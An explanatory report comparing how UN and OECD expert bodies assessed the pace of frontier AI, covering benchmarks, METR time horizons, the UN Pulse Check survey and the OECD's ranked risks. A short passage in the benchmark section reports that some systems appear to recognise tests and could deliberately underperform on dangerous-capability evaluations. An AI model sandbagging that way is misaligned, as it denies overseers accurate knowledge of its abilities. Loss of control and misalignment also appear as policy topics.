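# UN and OECD assessments of how fast frontier AI capabilities could advance

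## The bodies, their documents and how AI speed is measured

Between 2023 and 2026, the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published several expert assessments of the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work concerns the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The pace matters to governments because laws, school curricula and power grids take years to change, and a plan that fits today's systems may not fit the ones in use when it takes effect. The assessments had different authors and different degrees of official backing, and "fast" did not always mean the same thing in each.

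### The two organisations

The UN has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world. Each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, but it can create UN bodies and set their tasks. The OECD has about forty members, most of them wealthy market democracies. It collects statistics, compares national policies and writes standards that members follow voluntarily. These include the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023).

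The UN's main claim to authority here is its reach. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) counted the parties to seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD AI Principles. Seven countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Governments in the larger group have had no part in writing OECD texts and may reasonably ask whose concerns those texts reflect.

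The OECD has a permanent analytical staff, and its employees drafted its most detailed work on the pace of AI. The UN turned to outside experts, and the General Assembly barred UN employees from its scientific panel. The OECD also hears from some non-member countries through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group it now hosts. Delegations from India and Saudi Arabia, for example, commented on the OECD's latest scenarios. A wide membership and a skilled secretariat affect who will listen to a forecast, but they don't make it correct.

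### Five documents, and a sixth from outside

The Advisory Body worked for a year from October 2023. The United Nations chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. Their recommendations included a standing scientific panel on AI, and the UN General Assembly set one up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN panel), has 40 members. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others on AI governance. The panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July 2026, days before the Global Dialogue first met in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) announced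 at the launch that a comprehensive report should follow in 2027.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures supplied much of the thinking behind the organisation's report *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which sets out ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. Little more than a year later, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) described four possible courses for AI progress, from a stall to an acceleration.

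| Document | Author and date | Legal status | Whose views it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Advice to the Secretary-General; binds nobody | A majority consensus of members in their personal capacity; no member has to endorse every point |
| *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* | OECD, November 2024 | OECD policy paper; binds nobody | The OECD is the listed author; its abstract credits insights from the Expert Group |
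| Resolution 79/325 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Formal decision; creates the UN panel and the Global Dialogue | The General Assembly's own; no disclaimer |
| *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* | Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | OECD working paper; binds nobody | The authors' own, and not the official views of the OECD or of OECD or GPAI member countries |
| *Preliminary Report* | UN panel, July 2026 | Scientific assessment; may inform policy but not prescribe it | A broad consensus of members in their personal capacity; not the views of the UN |

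A headline such as "UN says AI is accelerating" would be wrong because the panel's disclaimer separates its findings from the views of the UN. Attributing the OECD scenarios to the OECD itself would also be wrong. Only the resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote, expresses governments' own views, and it contains no judgement about the speed of AI.

In both UN expert reports, members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement in almost identical wording. A statement about the speed of AI progress that most of 40 people can accept will tend to be cautious, and readers cannot tell from it whether the dissenters thought it too strong or too weak.

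Both organisations also have ties to a separate assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 mandated it as a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how well safety measures work. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Neither the panel nor the writers endorse any particular policy.

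The ties between these assessments go beyond nominations. Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writing team for discussions and input. The scenarios also contributed to the Safety Report, according to a note accompanying the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and advised on the OECD scenarios. Stuart Russell, a co-chair of the OECD's expert group, also advised on the scenarios. Agreement between these assessments about the pace of AI is therefore some evidence, but weaker than if they had been produced independently.

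They also draw on much of the same data. The resolution asks the UN panel to synthesise existing research, and the OECD team reviewed literature, interviewed experts and extended existing trend lines. Neither ran its own tests to measure how fast frontier systems improve. For that, both relied heavily on the research organisations Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development, and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own.

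### What "how fast" can mean

Most of the data from Epoch AI and METR is about how quickly the best systems improve on tests. This is a fairly narrow meaning of speed, but it is the most convenient one and dominates the charts, because researchers can put a number on it within weeks of a new system's release.

A finance minister who asks how fast AI is moving usually wants to know when it will change output, wages and jobs. The UN panel describes a chain from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes, and each step can take a long time. Factories had electricity decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. The results also differ between countries. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data with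 effects close to zero on jobs, hours and wages. Test scores can therefore rise rapidly while the economy barely changes, so a lack of economic change is poor evidence that the technology has stalled.

Progress can be fast without accelerating, like a train travelling at a steady 200 kilometres per hour. With AI this distinction is harder to see, because some of the quantities involved grow by doubling. Something that doubles every six months adds more in each half-year than in the one before, which in everyday speech sounds like acceleration, but its doubling time (the time it takes to double) stays the same. The claim that the doubling time has become shorter is stronger than the claim that doubling continues at a steady rate.

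Authors do not always say whether they mean that progress is fast or that it is speeding up, though the second claim needs much stronger evidence. The Advisory Body referred to the "accelerating development of AI" in its 2024 executive summary but gave no measurement with the phrase. The UN panel was more careful two years later. It wrote that improvement had not slowed down and was "potentially accelerating", and it supported this with two data series.

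### Benchmarks and why they saturate

A benchmark is a standardised test that researchers use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctoral-level science questions. The best systems answered 36% of them correctly in 2023 and around 95% by the time of the UN panel's report. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

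These gains are very large, but they are hard to convert into a speed because a score cannot pass 100%. If one system scores 95%, its successor can gain at most five points, however much better it is. Researchers call this saturation. Scores flatten near the top of the scale, which can look like a slowdown in AI when the test simply lacks questions hard enough to show further improvement.

Scores at the bottom of the scale mislead in the other direction. Test writers want a benchmark that lasts, so they choose questions that current systems fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, and the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Low scores at launch are partly a result of this selection. A steep climb afterwards is real improvement, but the number of points gained per month depends on how the difficulty of the questions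 is spread, and a point on one test does not equal a fixed number of points on another.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines roughly 40 benchmarks into a single scale, so that newer and harder tests can take over as older ones saturate. However, its units are hard to interpret. A score of 150 is better than one of 140, but a minister cannot tell from the scores what a system can now do that it could not do before.

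Pooling does not fix faults in the underlying tests either, and the UN panel lists several. If a system's training data includes published test answers, its score may reflect memory more than skill. Some systems also appear to recognise when they are being tested, and could deliberately underperform on assessments of dangerous abilities. Because memorised answers raise measured progress while deliberate underperformance lowers it, an outside reader cannot apply a simple correction.

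### METR's time horizon

METR measures something easier to picture: the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. The method works as follows.

1. Researchers assemble tasks, mostly from software engineering and related research, that range from very short to very long.
2. Skilled people do the tasks. The time they need becomes the length of each task.
3. An AI agent, meaning a system that can plan and act with tools, attempts the same tasks without help. The researchers record whether it succeeds.
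4. They fit a curve to the results. Success is common on short tasks and becomes rarer as tasks get longer.
5. They find the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. That length is the agent's time horizon.

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, or work on it for much longer.

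Plotted against the release dates of successive systems, the horizon has grown roughly by doubling, and a short formula describes growth of this kind:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the time that has passed, d is the doubling time and h(t) is the horizon after time t. Suppose the best system starts with a horizon of one hour, and 28 months pass. If the doubling time is seven months, the horizon doubles four times and reaches 2⁴ = 16 hours, or two working days. If the doubling time is four months, it doubles seven times and reaches 2⁷ = 128 hours, a little over three working weeks.

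The UN panel's summary gives a range of four to seven months for the doubling time, d. Projections from the two ends of that range differ eightfold after a little over two years. The formula also treats d as constant, so anyone who uses it to look ahead to 2030 needs a separate reason to expect the trend to continue. Acceleration in the stricter sense would show up as a fall in d.

A 50% success rate is useful for comparing systems but is a poor standard for deciding whether to put one to work. An agent that succeeds half the time on a given kind of task would complete five in a row about 3% of the time, if each attempt is independent. A stricter threshold gives a shorter horizon for the same agent. In their OECD work, Hobbs and colleagues chart past progress at 50% success and their four future scenarios at 80%, so the two sets of hours are not directly comparable.

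The choice of tasks limits the measure at least as much. Software work suits testing because a computer can often check the result, which is not true of much other work. The OECD paper reports growing horizons in other areas, including vision-guided computer use, interpreting video and handling simulated objects. But it also lists abilities in which people remain ahead, such as continual learning, physical tasks and dealing with others in changing social settings. A horizon in software is weak evidence of any of these abilities, so a finding that agents can do a month of programming would not show that they can do a month of a nurse's or a manager's job.

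The cost of long tasks also limits what the time horizon can measure. It has no ceiling in principle, which is its great advantage over a percentage score, but any actual collection of tasks has a longest one. Someone has to build each long task and pay skilled people to spend days on it. The UN panel observes that such realistic test environments cost more to create than a knowledge quiz, and that few organisations have invested enough to create them. Once agents succeed at most of the longest tasks available, the estimate depends increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve and less on observed attempts.

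## The UN Advisory Body's 2024 report and its expert survey

The UN Secretary-General asked the Advisory Body how the world should govern AI and did not ask it for forecasts. Its terms of reference, reprinted in the final report, required an analysis of governance options by the end of 2023. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed plans for a new international agency. Because institutions that suit a slow-moving technology may fail with a fast one, the members still needed some view of how fast AI could advance, which they formed mostly by asking people.

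### Two reports in eleven months

The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society but spoke only for themselves. Some, such as Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, had first-hand knowledge of frontier AI. A small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology supported the group, using money from outside donors, mostly governments.

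The UN advisory body's interim report came out on 21 December 2023. The law professor David Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that this was only two months after the group was formed. In the introduction to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), the members wrote that institutions must prepare for an environment where "the pace of change is only going to increase". They used this strong forecast to argue for agile and flexible governance.

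The members consulted much more widely in 2024. They held 18 "deep dives" (expert discussions of particular topics) with more than 500 participants, and received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The United Nations puts the total, including other meetings, at more than 2,000 participants.

The deep dives covered subjects such as education, children, agriculture, gender and the future of work. Only one, on open-source AI and "technology direction", had a title about where the technology was going. According to the United Nations, that deep dive supported the members' belief that the future of AI was still undecided. The members contrasted a future of ever larger models from fewer companies with one of many small and medium-sized models from many places, and they wanted their recommendations to favour the smaller models. This view concerns who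 will control AI and doesn't address how fast the best systems will improve.

### How the final report treats speed

In the final report, the members describe AI, its development or its spread as "accelerating" in at least half a dozen places. They argue that regulators struggle with systems that are fast, opaque and autonomous. People usually remain legally responsible for a decision to automate something, but the mechanisms that hold them to account may not adapt in time. The members also expected their own analysis of existing governance arrangements to be out of date within months.

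The advisory body's members offered little evidence about the pace of AI progress. The United Nations report has no chart of benchmark scores or of growth in computing power, and its charts on the pace of AI show only opinions. Two other passages come close to forecasts. In a box on economics, the members say unnamed experts believe that generative AI will have transformative effects within the decade. Later, while arguing for a UN office on AI, they write of a "high probability of technical breakthroughs" that will dramatically change the available models. They cite nothing for that probability, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to predict its evolution.

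### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The opinions came from a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the Envoy's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024 at the Advisory Body's request. The office invited people from its own and the members' networks, including participants in the deep dives. It kept inviting people while the survey was open, particularly from regions often missing from discussions of AI, using referrals from early respondents and regional contacts. In total, 348 people from 68 countries responded.

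Half of the survey's respondents (175) were nationals of the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), a UN regional grouping that also includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The United States alone had 72 respondents, more than all of Africa. About 55% of respondents were men. The United Nations calls all the respondents AI experts, but only 127 (36%) reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. About three quarters reported expertise in the government, politics, law or ethics of AI and technology.

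The survey had two questions about speed, in which respondents compared the next 18 months with the previous three months. One was about technical change, such as the development and release of new models, and the other was about the adoption and application of AI in places such as business and government.

| Expected change in pace | Technical change | Adoption and application |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially accelerate | 30% | 34% |
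| Accelerate | 44% | 55% |
| Remain the same | 21% | 10% |
| Decelerate | 5% | 0% |
| Substantially decelerate | 0% | 0% |

In the survey, 74% of respondents expected technical change to speed up, and 89% expected adoption to speed up. Respondents from outside the Western European and Others Group (WEOG) were more likely than those inside it to expect technical acceleration. About nine in ten respondents in each group expected adoption to accelerate, but 41% of the non-WEOG group expected the acceleration to be substantial, compared with 28% of the WEOG group.

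Technical background made little difference to respondents' expectations. Among those who had trained or developed AI, 71% expected technical change to accelerate, compared with 76% of the rest, so the overall figure of 74% did not depend on respondents without this experience. For adoption, 94% of the first group and 87% of the second expected acceleration.

It is less clear what respondents meant by "accelerate". Someone who expected steady doubling could reasonably have chosen either "accelerate" or "remain the same". Others may have been thinking of the number of product launches, given the example in the question. The three-month baseline also makes the answers harder to interpret, because one or two big releases can change how fast progress feels over such a short period.

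### Concern about harm

Respondents also rated their concern that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Thirty-one percent were very concerned, 40% concerned, 18% somewhat concerned, 9% slightly concerned and 2% not concerned. Half were more concerned than they had been three months earlier, and almost none were less concerned.

The averages by region, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries:

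| Region of nationality | Respondents | Average concern |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 67 | 4.26 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.07 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 4.00 |
| WEOG | 175 | 3.93 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.79 |

Respondents then rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm. Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation, ranked first, with 78% concerned or very concerned. State use of AI in armed conflict followed at 75%, and inequality from concentrated control over AI at 74%. "Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", with loss of human control over autonomous agents as the survey's example, ranked second to last at 42%. Unintended interactions among several AI systems ranked last at 38%.

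Respondents from outside WEOG were more concerned about loss of control than those within it, although the issue is often treated as a preoccupation of rich countries. In the United Nations breakdown, average concern was 2.95 among WEOG respondents and 3.28 among everyone else, one of the two widest gaps in the list. The averages for Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific were all close to 3.3. This is evidence against the idea that only Western experts raise the issue, but loss of control still ranked low in every region, so it was not a leading concern of the global South.

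The survey did not separate how likely respondents thought harm was from how severe they thought it would be, so the finding that seven in ten were concerned is not a forecast that harm would rise. A respondent could be very concerned about AI in warfare because the damage would be terrible, while thinking the problem was unlikely to get much worse within 18 months.

### What such a sample can show

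The United Nations describes the respondents as a "strong, balanced global sample", which is fair in some respects. Women were more concerned than men about every harm on the list, but the proportions of men and women were almost identical inside and outside the WEOG, so gender is unlikely to explain differences between those two groups. The survey is good evidence that in mid-2024 it was common for people of many nationalities who followed AI governance closely to expect faster progress.

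The survey cannot show what share of the world's AI experts held that view. Its 348 respondents were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a sample that size, about five percentage points either way, does not apply. The Envoy's office recruited through its own contacts and then through their contacts, and the report does not give the number of people who ignored the invitation. People already involved in a UN effort to govern AI may well find the subject more urgent than their colleagues do. Some respondents had also attended the deep dives, so the Advisory Body's members were partly hearing from the same people twice.

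The regional results need extra care, partly because only thirteen respondents represent Eastern Europe. Even if the office had drawn them at random, their average could easily be off by half a point on the five-point scale, which is more than the gap between the averages for Africa and Asia-Pacific. Respondents from outside the WEOG were also less likely to work in the private sector and more likely to work for governments or universities, so some of the apparent difference between regions may reflect differences in profession.

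The forecast also cannot be scored properly. The 18 months ended in November 2025, but the question included no measure for deciding whether the pace had risen. Respondents gave no probabilities, and the survey included no questions about 2030 or any particular ability.

The survey's most useful predictions may have been in the written answers. When asked which emerging trends could have the most surprising or significant effect on AI risks, about one in six of the respondents most worried about unintended harms named agentic systems, meaning AI that acts with some independence. That was probably no more than 16 people, because few respondents were very concerned about those harms. The Advisory Body's members mentioned the prediction twice but did not develop it further.

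### The opportunity scan

The same office ran a second survey, the opportunity scan, from 9 to 21 August 2024. The office invited more than 1,000 people, and 121 from 38 countries replied, a response rate of at most about 12%. Only the 78 respondents who reported knowledge of poorer countries received the questions about those countries. The scan covered only benefits, so it cannot be compared with the Pulse Check to determine whether experts were more hopeful or fearful overall.

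What it adds is a question with a date attached. Respondents said when they thought a major positive impact from AI would become at least 50% likely. The United Nations reported these shares for "within three years or sooner":

| Area of major positive impact | High and upper-middle-income countries | Lower-middle and lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific discovery | About 70% | 28% |
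| More economic activity | About 50% | 32% |
| Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals | 46% | 21% |

In 2015, UN member states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) to meet by 2030. About four in ten respondents expected AI to take at least ten years to have a major effect on the goals in poorer countries, well after that deadline. Respondents attributed this more to a lack of the foundations for using AI than to the technology, and 65% rated poorer communications and technological infrastructure as a very important barrier. Someone could therefore expect AI progress to accelerate and still expect AI's benefits to reach poor countries slowly.

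Another question in the scan asked respondents to rate the impact they expected over the next three years, without mentioning a 50% chance. Fewer respondents expected a major effect on science or the economy when asked this way. The members suggested in a footnote that the probability wording might explain the difference. If so, the exact percentages in both surveys deserve less weight than their general direction.

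### The near-term choice

During their consultations, the advisory body's members met people who foresaw boundless benefits from AI and others who feared division, unemployment and "even extinction". The members wrote that they did not know whether the utopian or the dystopian future was more likely, and that the technology might lead to neither. They therefore focused the report on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact".

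Because of this decision, the report omits some of the ideas most closely tied to very fast progress and mentions others only in passing.

| Subject | Treatment in the final report |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work | No mention, even in the list of abbreviations |
| AI that improves itself or automates AI research | No mention |
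| Superintelligence | One mention, as a possible reason for stronger institutions; the members add that today's systems do not show it |
| Loss of control | An example in the Pulse Check, a footnote about possible bans on uncontrollable systems, and a possible reason for stronger institutions |
| Extinction | A fear that some people voiced in the consultations, mentioned in the summary and again in the main text |

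The members never raised self-improvement, the omission that matters most for judging how fast AI could advance. If AI systems could do much of the work of building their successors, progress might speed up in a way that past experience would not reveal.

Their reasoning also has a gap. If nobody can predict how AI will evolve, the range of plausible futures is wide and includes rapid change. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid betting on one outcome, but it does not by itself justify leaving the more distant outcomes unexamined. A group can describe several futures without saying which is most likely.

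### An international agency, but not yet

The members accepted that their preference for light institutions might not hold in the longer term if risks became more acute and the stakes of the opportunities rose. The United Nations report's executive summary, which is all that most busy readers will have seen, says "such calculations may change", while the main text says they "will change".

The stronger institution the members considered was an international AI agency that could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. They did not recommend creating it, because they judged that the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far" and saw little appetite among governments for an expensive new organisation. They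 also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. These judgements are mainly political, and the members did not base them on a finding that AI was progressing slowly.

The Advisory Body's members looked at earlier institutions for guidance and found no close match. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency, countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept checks that they are not building weapons. But nuclear work needs particular materials, and states control much of the supply. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected weaponised AI to be neither. Civil aviation has common safety rules that work well, but regulators can separate civilian from military aircraft far more easily than civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI.

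What would set the change in motion? The members listed "possible thresholds":

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs in AI systems of qualities that suggest the emergence of superintelligence.

None of these candidate triggers is workable as written. The members did not define superintelligence or choose a test for it, gave no measure of uncontrollability, and left the decision to begin a formal process to member states. The wording about a mere "prospect" is especially loose. The members had already written that no one understood AI well enough to control its outputs fully, so a worried government could argue that AI had crossed this threshold before the report came out, while a less concerned one could wait for an actual disaster.

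The Advisory Body's members wrote that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that begins only once a threat has emerged may come too late. This is one half of the evidence dilemma, in which waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late, while acting early means acting on weak evidence. They proposed a "watching brief" in which experts would watch for emerging threats, perhaps through the scientific panel the members were recommending. Monitoring can shorten the delay between a warning and a decision, but not the years that governments may then need to negotiate a treaty.

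### Was it the right choice?

The best argument for staying with the near term is that it produced results. Such a varied group would probably have split over any forecast of AGI, and sceptical governments could have used the dispute to dismiss the rest of the report. A scientific panel and a regular dialogue are worth having whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so the members did not need to agree on its speed first. The final report came out on 19 September 2024. According to a United Nations timeline, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September, which approved the panel and the dialogue in principle.

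The evidence available in 2024 also supported a modest approach. METR did not publish its time-horizon measurements until 2025, and the members had no comparable way to measure progress in units a government could use. Many of the people they consulted already faced pressing problems, including weak infrastructure and a lack of local data, and might have felt that another report, this time about superintelligence, did not address their concerns.

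The argument against the near-term focus is that the members themselves thought breakthroughs highly probable and warned that a late response might fail. Given those beliefs, work on the institutions that take longest to build should have started early, but the near-term focus delayed it. Their historical examples should also have worried them more than they did. In their account, limits on chemical weapons began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and culminated in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, more than ninety years after the start. A similar timetable would be safe for AI only if AI advanced very slowly.

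The appeal to science does not justify the choice either. The report's near-term evidence on the pace of AI was an opinion survey of people its organisers could reach, which is no stronger than the evidence a careful study of longer-term scenarios could have used. The members could have kept all seven recommendations and added a chapter, with measurable thresholds, on what governments should do if progress became much faster.

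The first case explains why the report succeeded politically, but the second is stronger on the assessment of speed, and the dates support it. The Pulse Check covered experts' expectations for the 18 months to November 2025. The General Assembly created the UN panel only three months before that period ended, and the panel published its first findings in July 2026, after it had ended.

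## The OECD expert group's ranking of future AI risks and benefits

The UN Advisory Body's members kept mostly to the near term, while the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures took a longer view. The OECD group first met on 13 July 2023, three months before the Advisory Body began work. Its task was to assess possible AI milestones, benefits, risks and solutions early enough for governments to act on them. Its work informed the three lists of ten in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which the OECD published on 14 November 2024. Several of the risks depend on how fast AI advances, but the survey behind the lists had no scale for rating that speed.

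### Who was in the group

Two OECD teams ran the group. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory follows AI policy, and the Strategic Foresight Unit helps governments prepare for several possible futures. Before the group was formed, OECD staff had questioned leading AI technologists about emerging risks at a closed workshop, as part of a wider OECD initiative on global existential risks (OECD, 2023).

The group's three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads work on AI ethics at IBM; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. According to the OECD (2023) summary of the first meeting, the 54 founding members came from at least 21 countries and from government, companies, universities and civil society. About a third were women. A year later the group had more than 65 members.

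Most meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak freely about a disputed subject, but the published summaries therefore attribute views to "one expert" or "several members". Readers cannot tell whether a doubt about rapid progress came from an AI developer, a philosopher or a civil servant.

### From 131 items to three lists of ten

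OECD staff first collected possible benefits, risks and solutions from research and from the organisation's earlier events. Members then commented on the draft and suggested additions. According to the OECD summary of the second meeting, the resulting list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.

From August 2023, members gave each item two scores from 0 to 10. For the first, which measured importance, they answered the question "how important is it that governments focus on this item?" They had to weigh the size and probability of the possible effects together. A score of 4 meant a somewhat important issue, 8 meant one of the most important issues for governments and the international community, and 10 meant the most important of all.

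The second score was for actionability. Members assumed that political will existed and judged how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years. The scale ran from zero, where governments had no meaningful way to act even together, to ten, where those countries alone were nearly certain to remove almost all of the risk or to secure the benefit.

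Staff plotted the two scores against each other. They classed items with high scores on both as "policy opportunities" and important items that looked hard to act on as "heightened attention needed". They also calculated the variance of members' scores for each item, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average.

The group discussed early results in two sessions, on 18 and 20 September 2023. Responses were still arriving, so the OECD left the scores out of its summary. It did not give the number of respondents, but only members took part, so there were at most about 65. Some members complained about the survey's length. A complete response required 262 judgements, two for each item, and respondents probably did not think carefully about all of them.

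Staff then took the top fifth of items by importance, about 26, kept those in the upper half of the actionability scale, and turned them into pairs of desirable and undesirable futures. In one undesirable future, international competition drives a race to the bottom on safety and ethics. Members worked through scenarios based on these futures at their third meeting, on 9 November 2023.

By June 2024 the long lists had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. According to the OECD summary of that month's meeting, Rossi told members that a draft report now set out the ten most important items of each kind, with an analysis of where governments had already acted. Members could still send comments. The draft then went to the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, a body of national delegates, for review before publication.

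The final lists are the same length but were drawn from pools of different sizes. Nearly half of the benefits were selected, compared with about a quarter of the risks and 15% of the policy options. In the early results, members also rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits. With a single cut-off score for both, the final lists would therefore probably have included more risks than benefits, and listing ten of each was a choice about presentation.

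### The three lists

In *AI’s potential futures*, the OECD summarised the paper for a general audience and gave the items in this order:

| | Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
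| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| 4 | Progress on global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Measures against competitive races |
| 6 | Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in AI safety research |
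| 7 | Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparation of workers |
| 8 | Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| 9 | More powerful citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Measures against concentration of power |
| 10 | Transparent and accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

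The OECD numbered the items in this summary but did not print scores beside them or call the order a ranking. Even if the items are listed by importance, the gaps between them are unknown. The third and eighth items could be two points apart on the scale, or a tenth of a point.

### Where speed enters

Three of the ten risks are directly linked to the pace of progress. One of them, ranked third, is that companies and countries racing to beat one another will put speed before safety, test too little and release harmful systems. This could happen even if capabilities improved slowly, because rivals can rush small improvements to market too. The high ranking therefore suggests that the group's members thought developers were in a hurry, but it is much weaker evidence that they expected the technology to advance quickly.

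Misaligned objectives, ranked fourth, are the risk on the short list closest to loss of control. People cannot easily specify goals for an AI system that fully match what they intend. The OECD's example is a tool for sorting job applications that learns to repeat past discrimination. The entry mentions systems with more autonomy and "possible catastrophic consequences" only at the end. An expert worried about biased hiring and one worried about human extinction could both have scored this item highly, for very different reasons.

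The risk ranked eighth is that governments cannot regulate AI fast enough, which leaves safety and ethical questions unanswered. It is the only one of the three risks that directly compares the speed of AI with the speed of regulation. But the gap can grow because AI speeds up or because legislatures are slow, and an importance score does not show which is the cause.

Manipulation and disinformation rank second, above all three risks tied to speed. Concentration of power is fifth, just below misaligned objectives, and inequality is tenth. Races and misalignment were therefore at least as prominent on this list as several harms that governments already recognised. The paper's abstract names five of the ten risks (cyberattacks, manipulation, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and inequality) but none of the three tied to speed.

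By contrast, unintended autonomous actions by AI ranked second to last among the 14 harms in the Advisory Body's Pulse Check. The two results do not necessarily conflict. Pulse Check respondents rated their concern about the next 18 months, whereas OECD members judged what governments should focus on and considered a horizon of 10 to 20 years for at least one of their scores. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely before 2035 and disastrous afterwards could rate it low in the Pulse Check and high in the OECD exercise.

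### Disagreement over AGI

Members disagreed from the first meeting about whether artificial general intelligence was possible, what it would do, and how much attention it deserved compared with narrower, more immediate problems. They agreed that the group should respect diverging views and not force a moderate consensus, in both its discussions and its publications.

The fullest record of the dispute comes from June 2024. Several members wanted a dedicated line of work on AGI, including how people might keep control of it, and asked what would follow if it arrived "by 2027 or sooner", as some experts and company leaders were predicting. Others doubted that AGI was a coherent concept. Some thought it already received too much attention from both pessimists and enthusiasts. One member argued that large technology companies often drove the discussion to attract funding, and pointed out that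 narrower systems could pose tremendous challenges without reaching AGI.

One member tried to get round the argument by suggesting the group study "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically but weaknesses remain, such as the tendency of language models to make things up. This approach would let governments prepare for a sharp advance in one area without first settling whether machines will match people in all of them.

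In *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), the OECD called AGI a "controversial concept" and described it as machines with human-level or greater intelligence across a broad spectrum of contexts. It reported that some experts feared humans could lose control of such machines, while others thought the subject a distraction from near-term risks. The OECD did not say how many experts held each view, what probabilities they gave or which dates they had in mind.

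The OECD's summary of the November 2024 paper also mentions AGI under economic benefits. The estimates there range from a 1–7% rise in world output by 2033 to a "speculative" tenfold increase over decades if "hypothetical" forms of AGI appear. The low estimates amount to less than one percentage point of growth a year, while a tenfold increase over three decades would mean about 8% a year. The size of this benefit therefore depends almost entirely on whether AGI will appear, which the group had not settled. The words "speculative" and "hypothetical" are the only guide to how seriously readers should take the upper figure.

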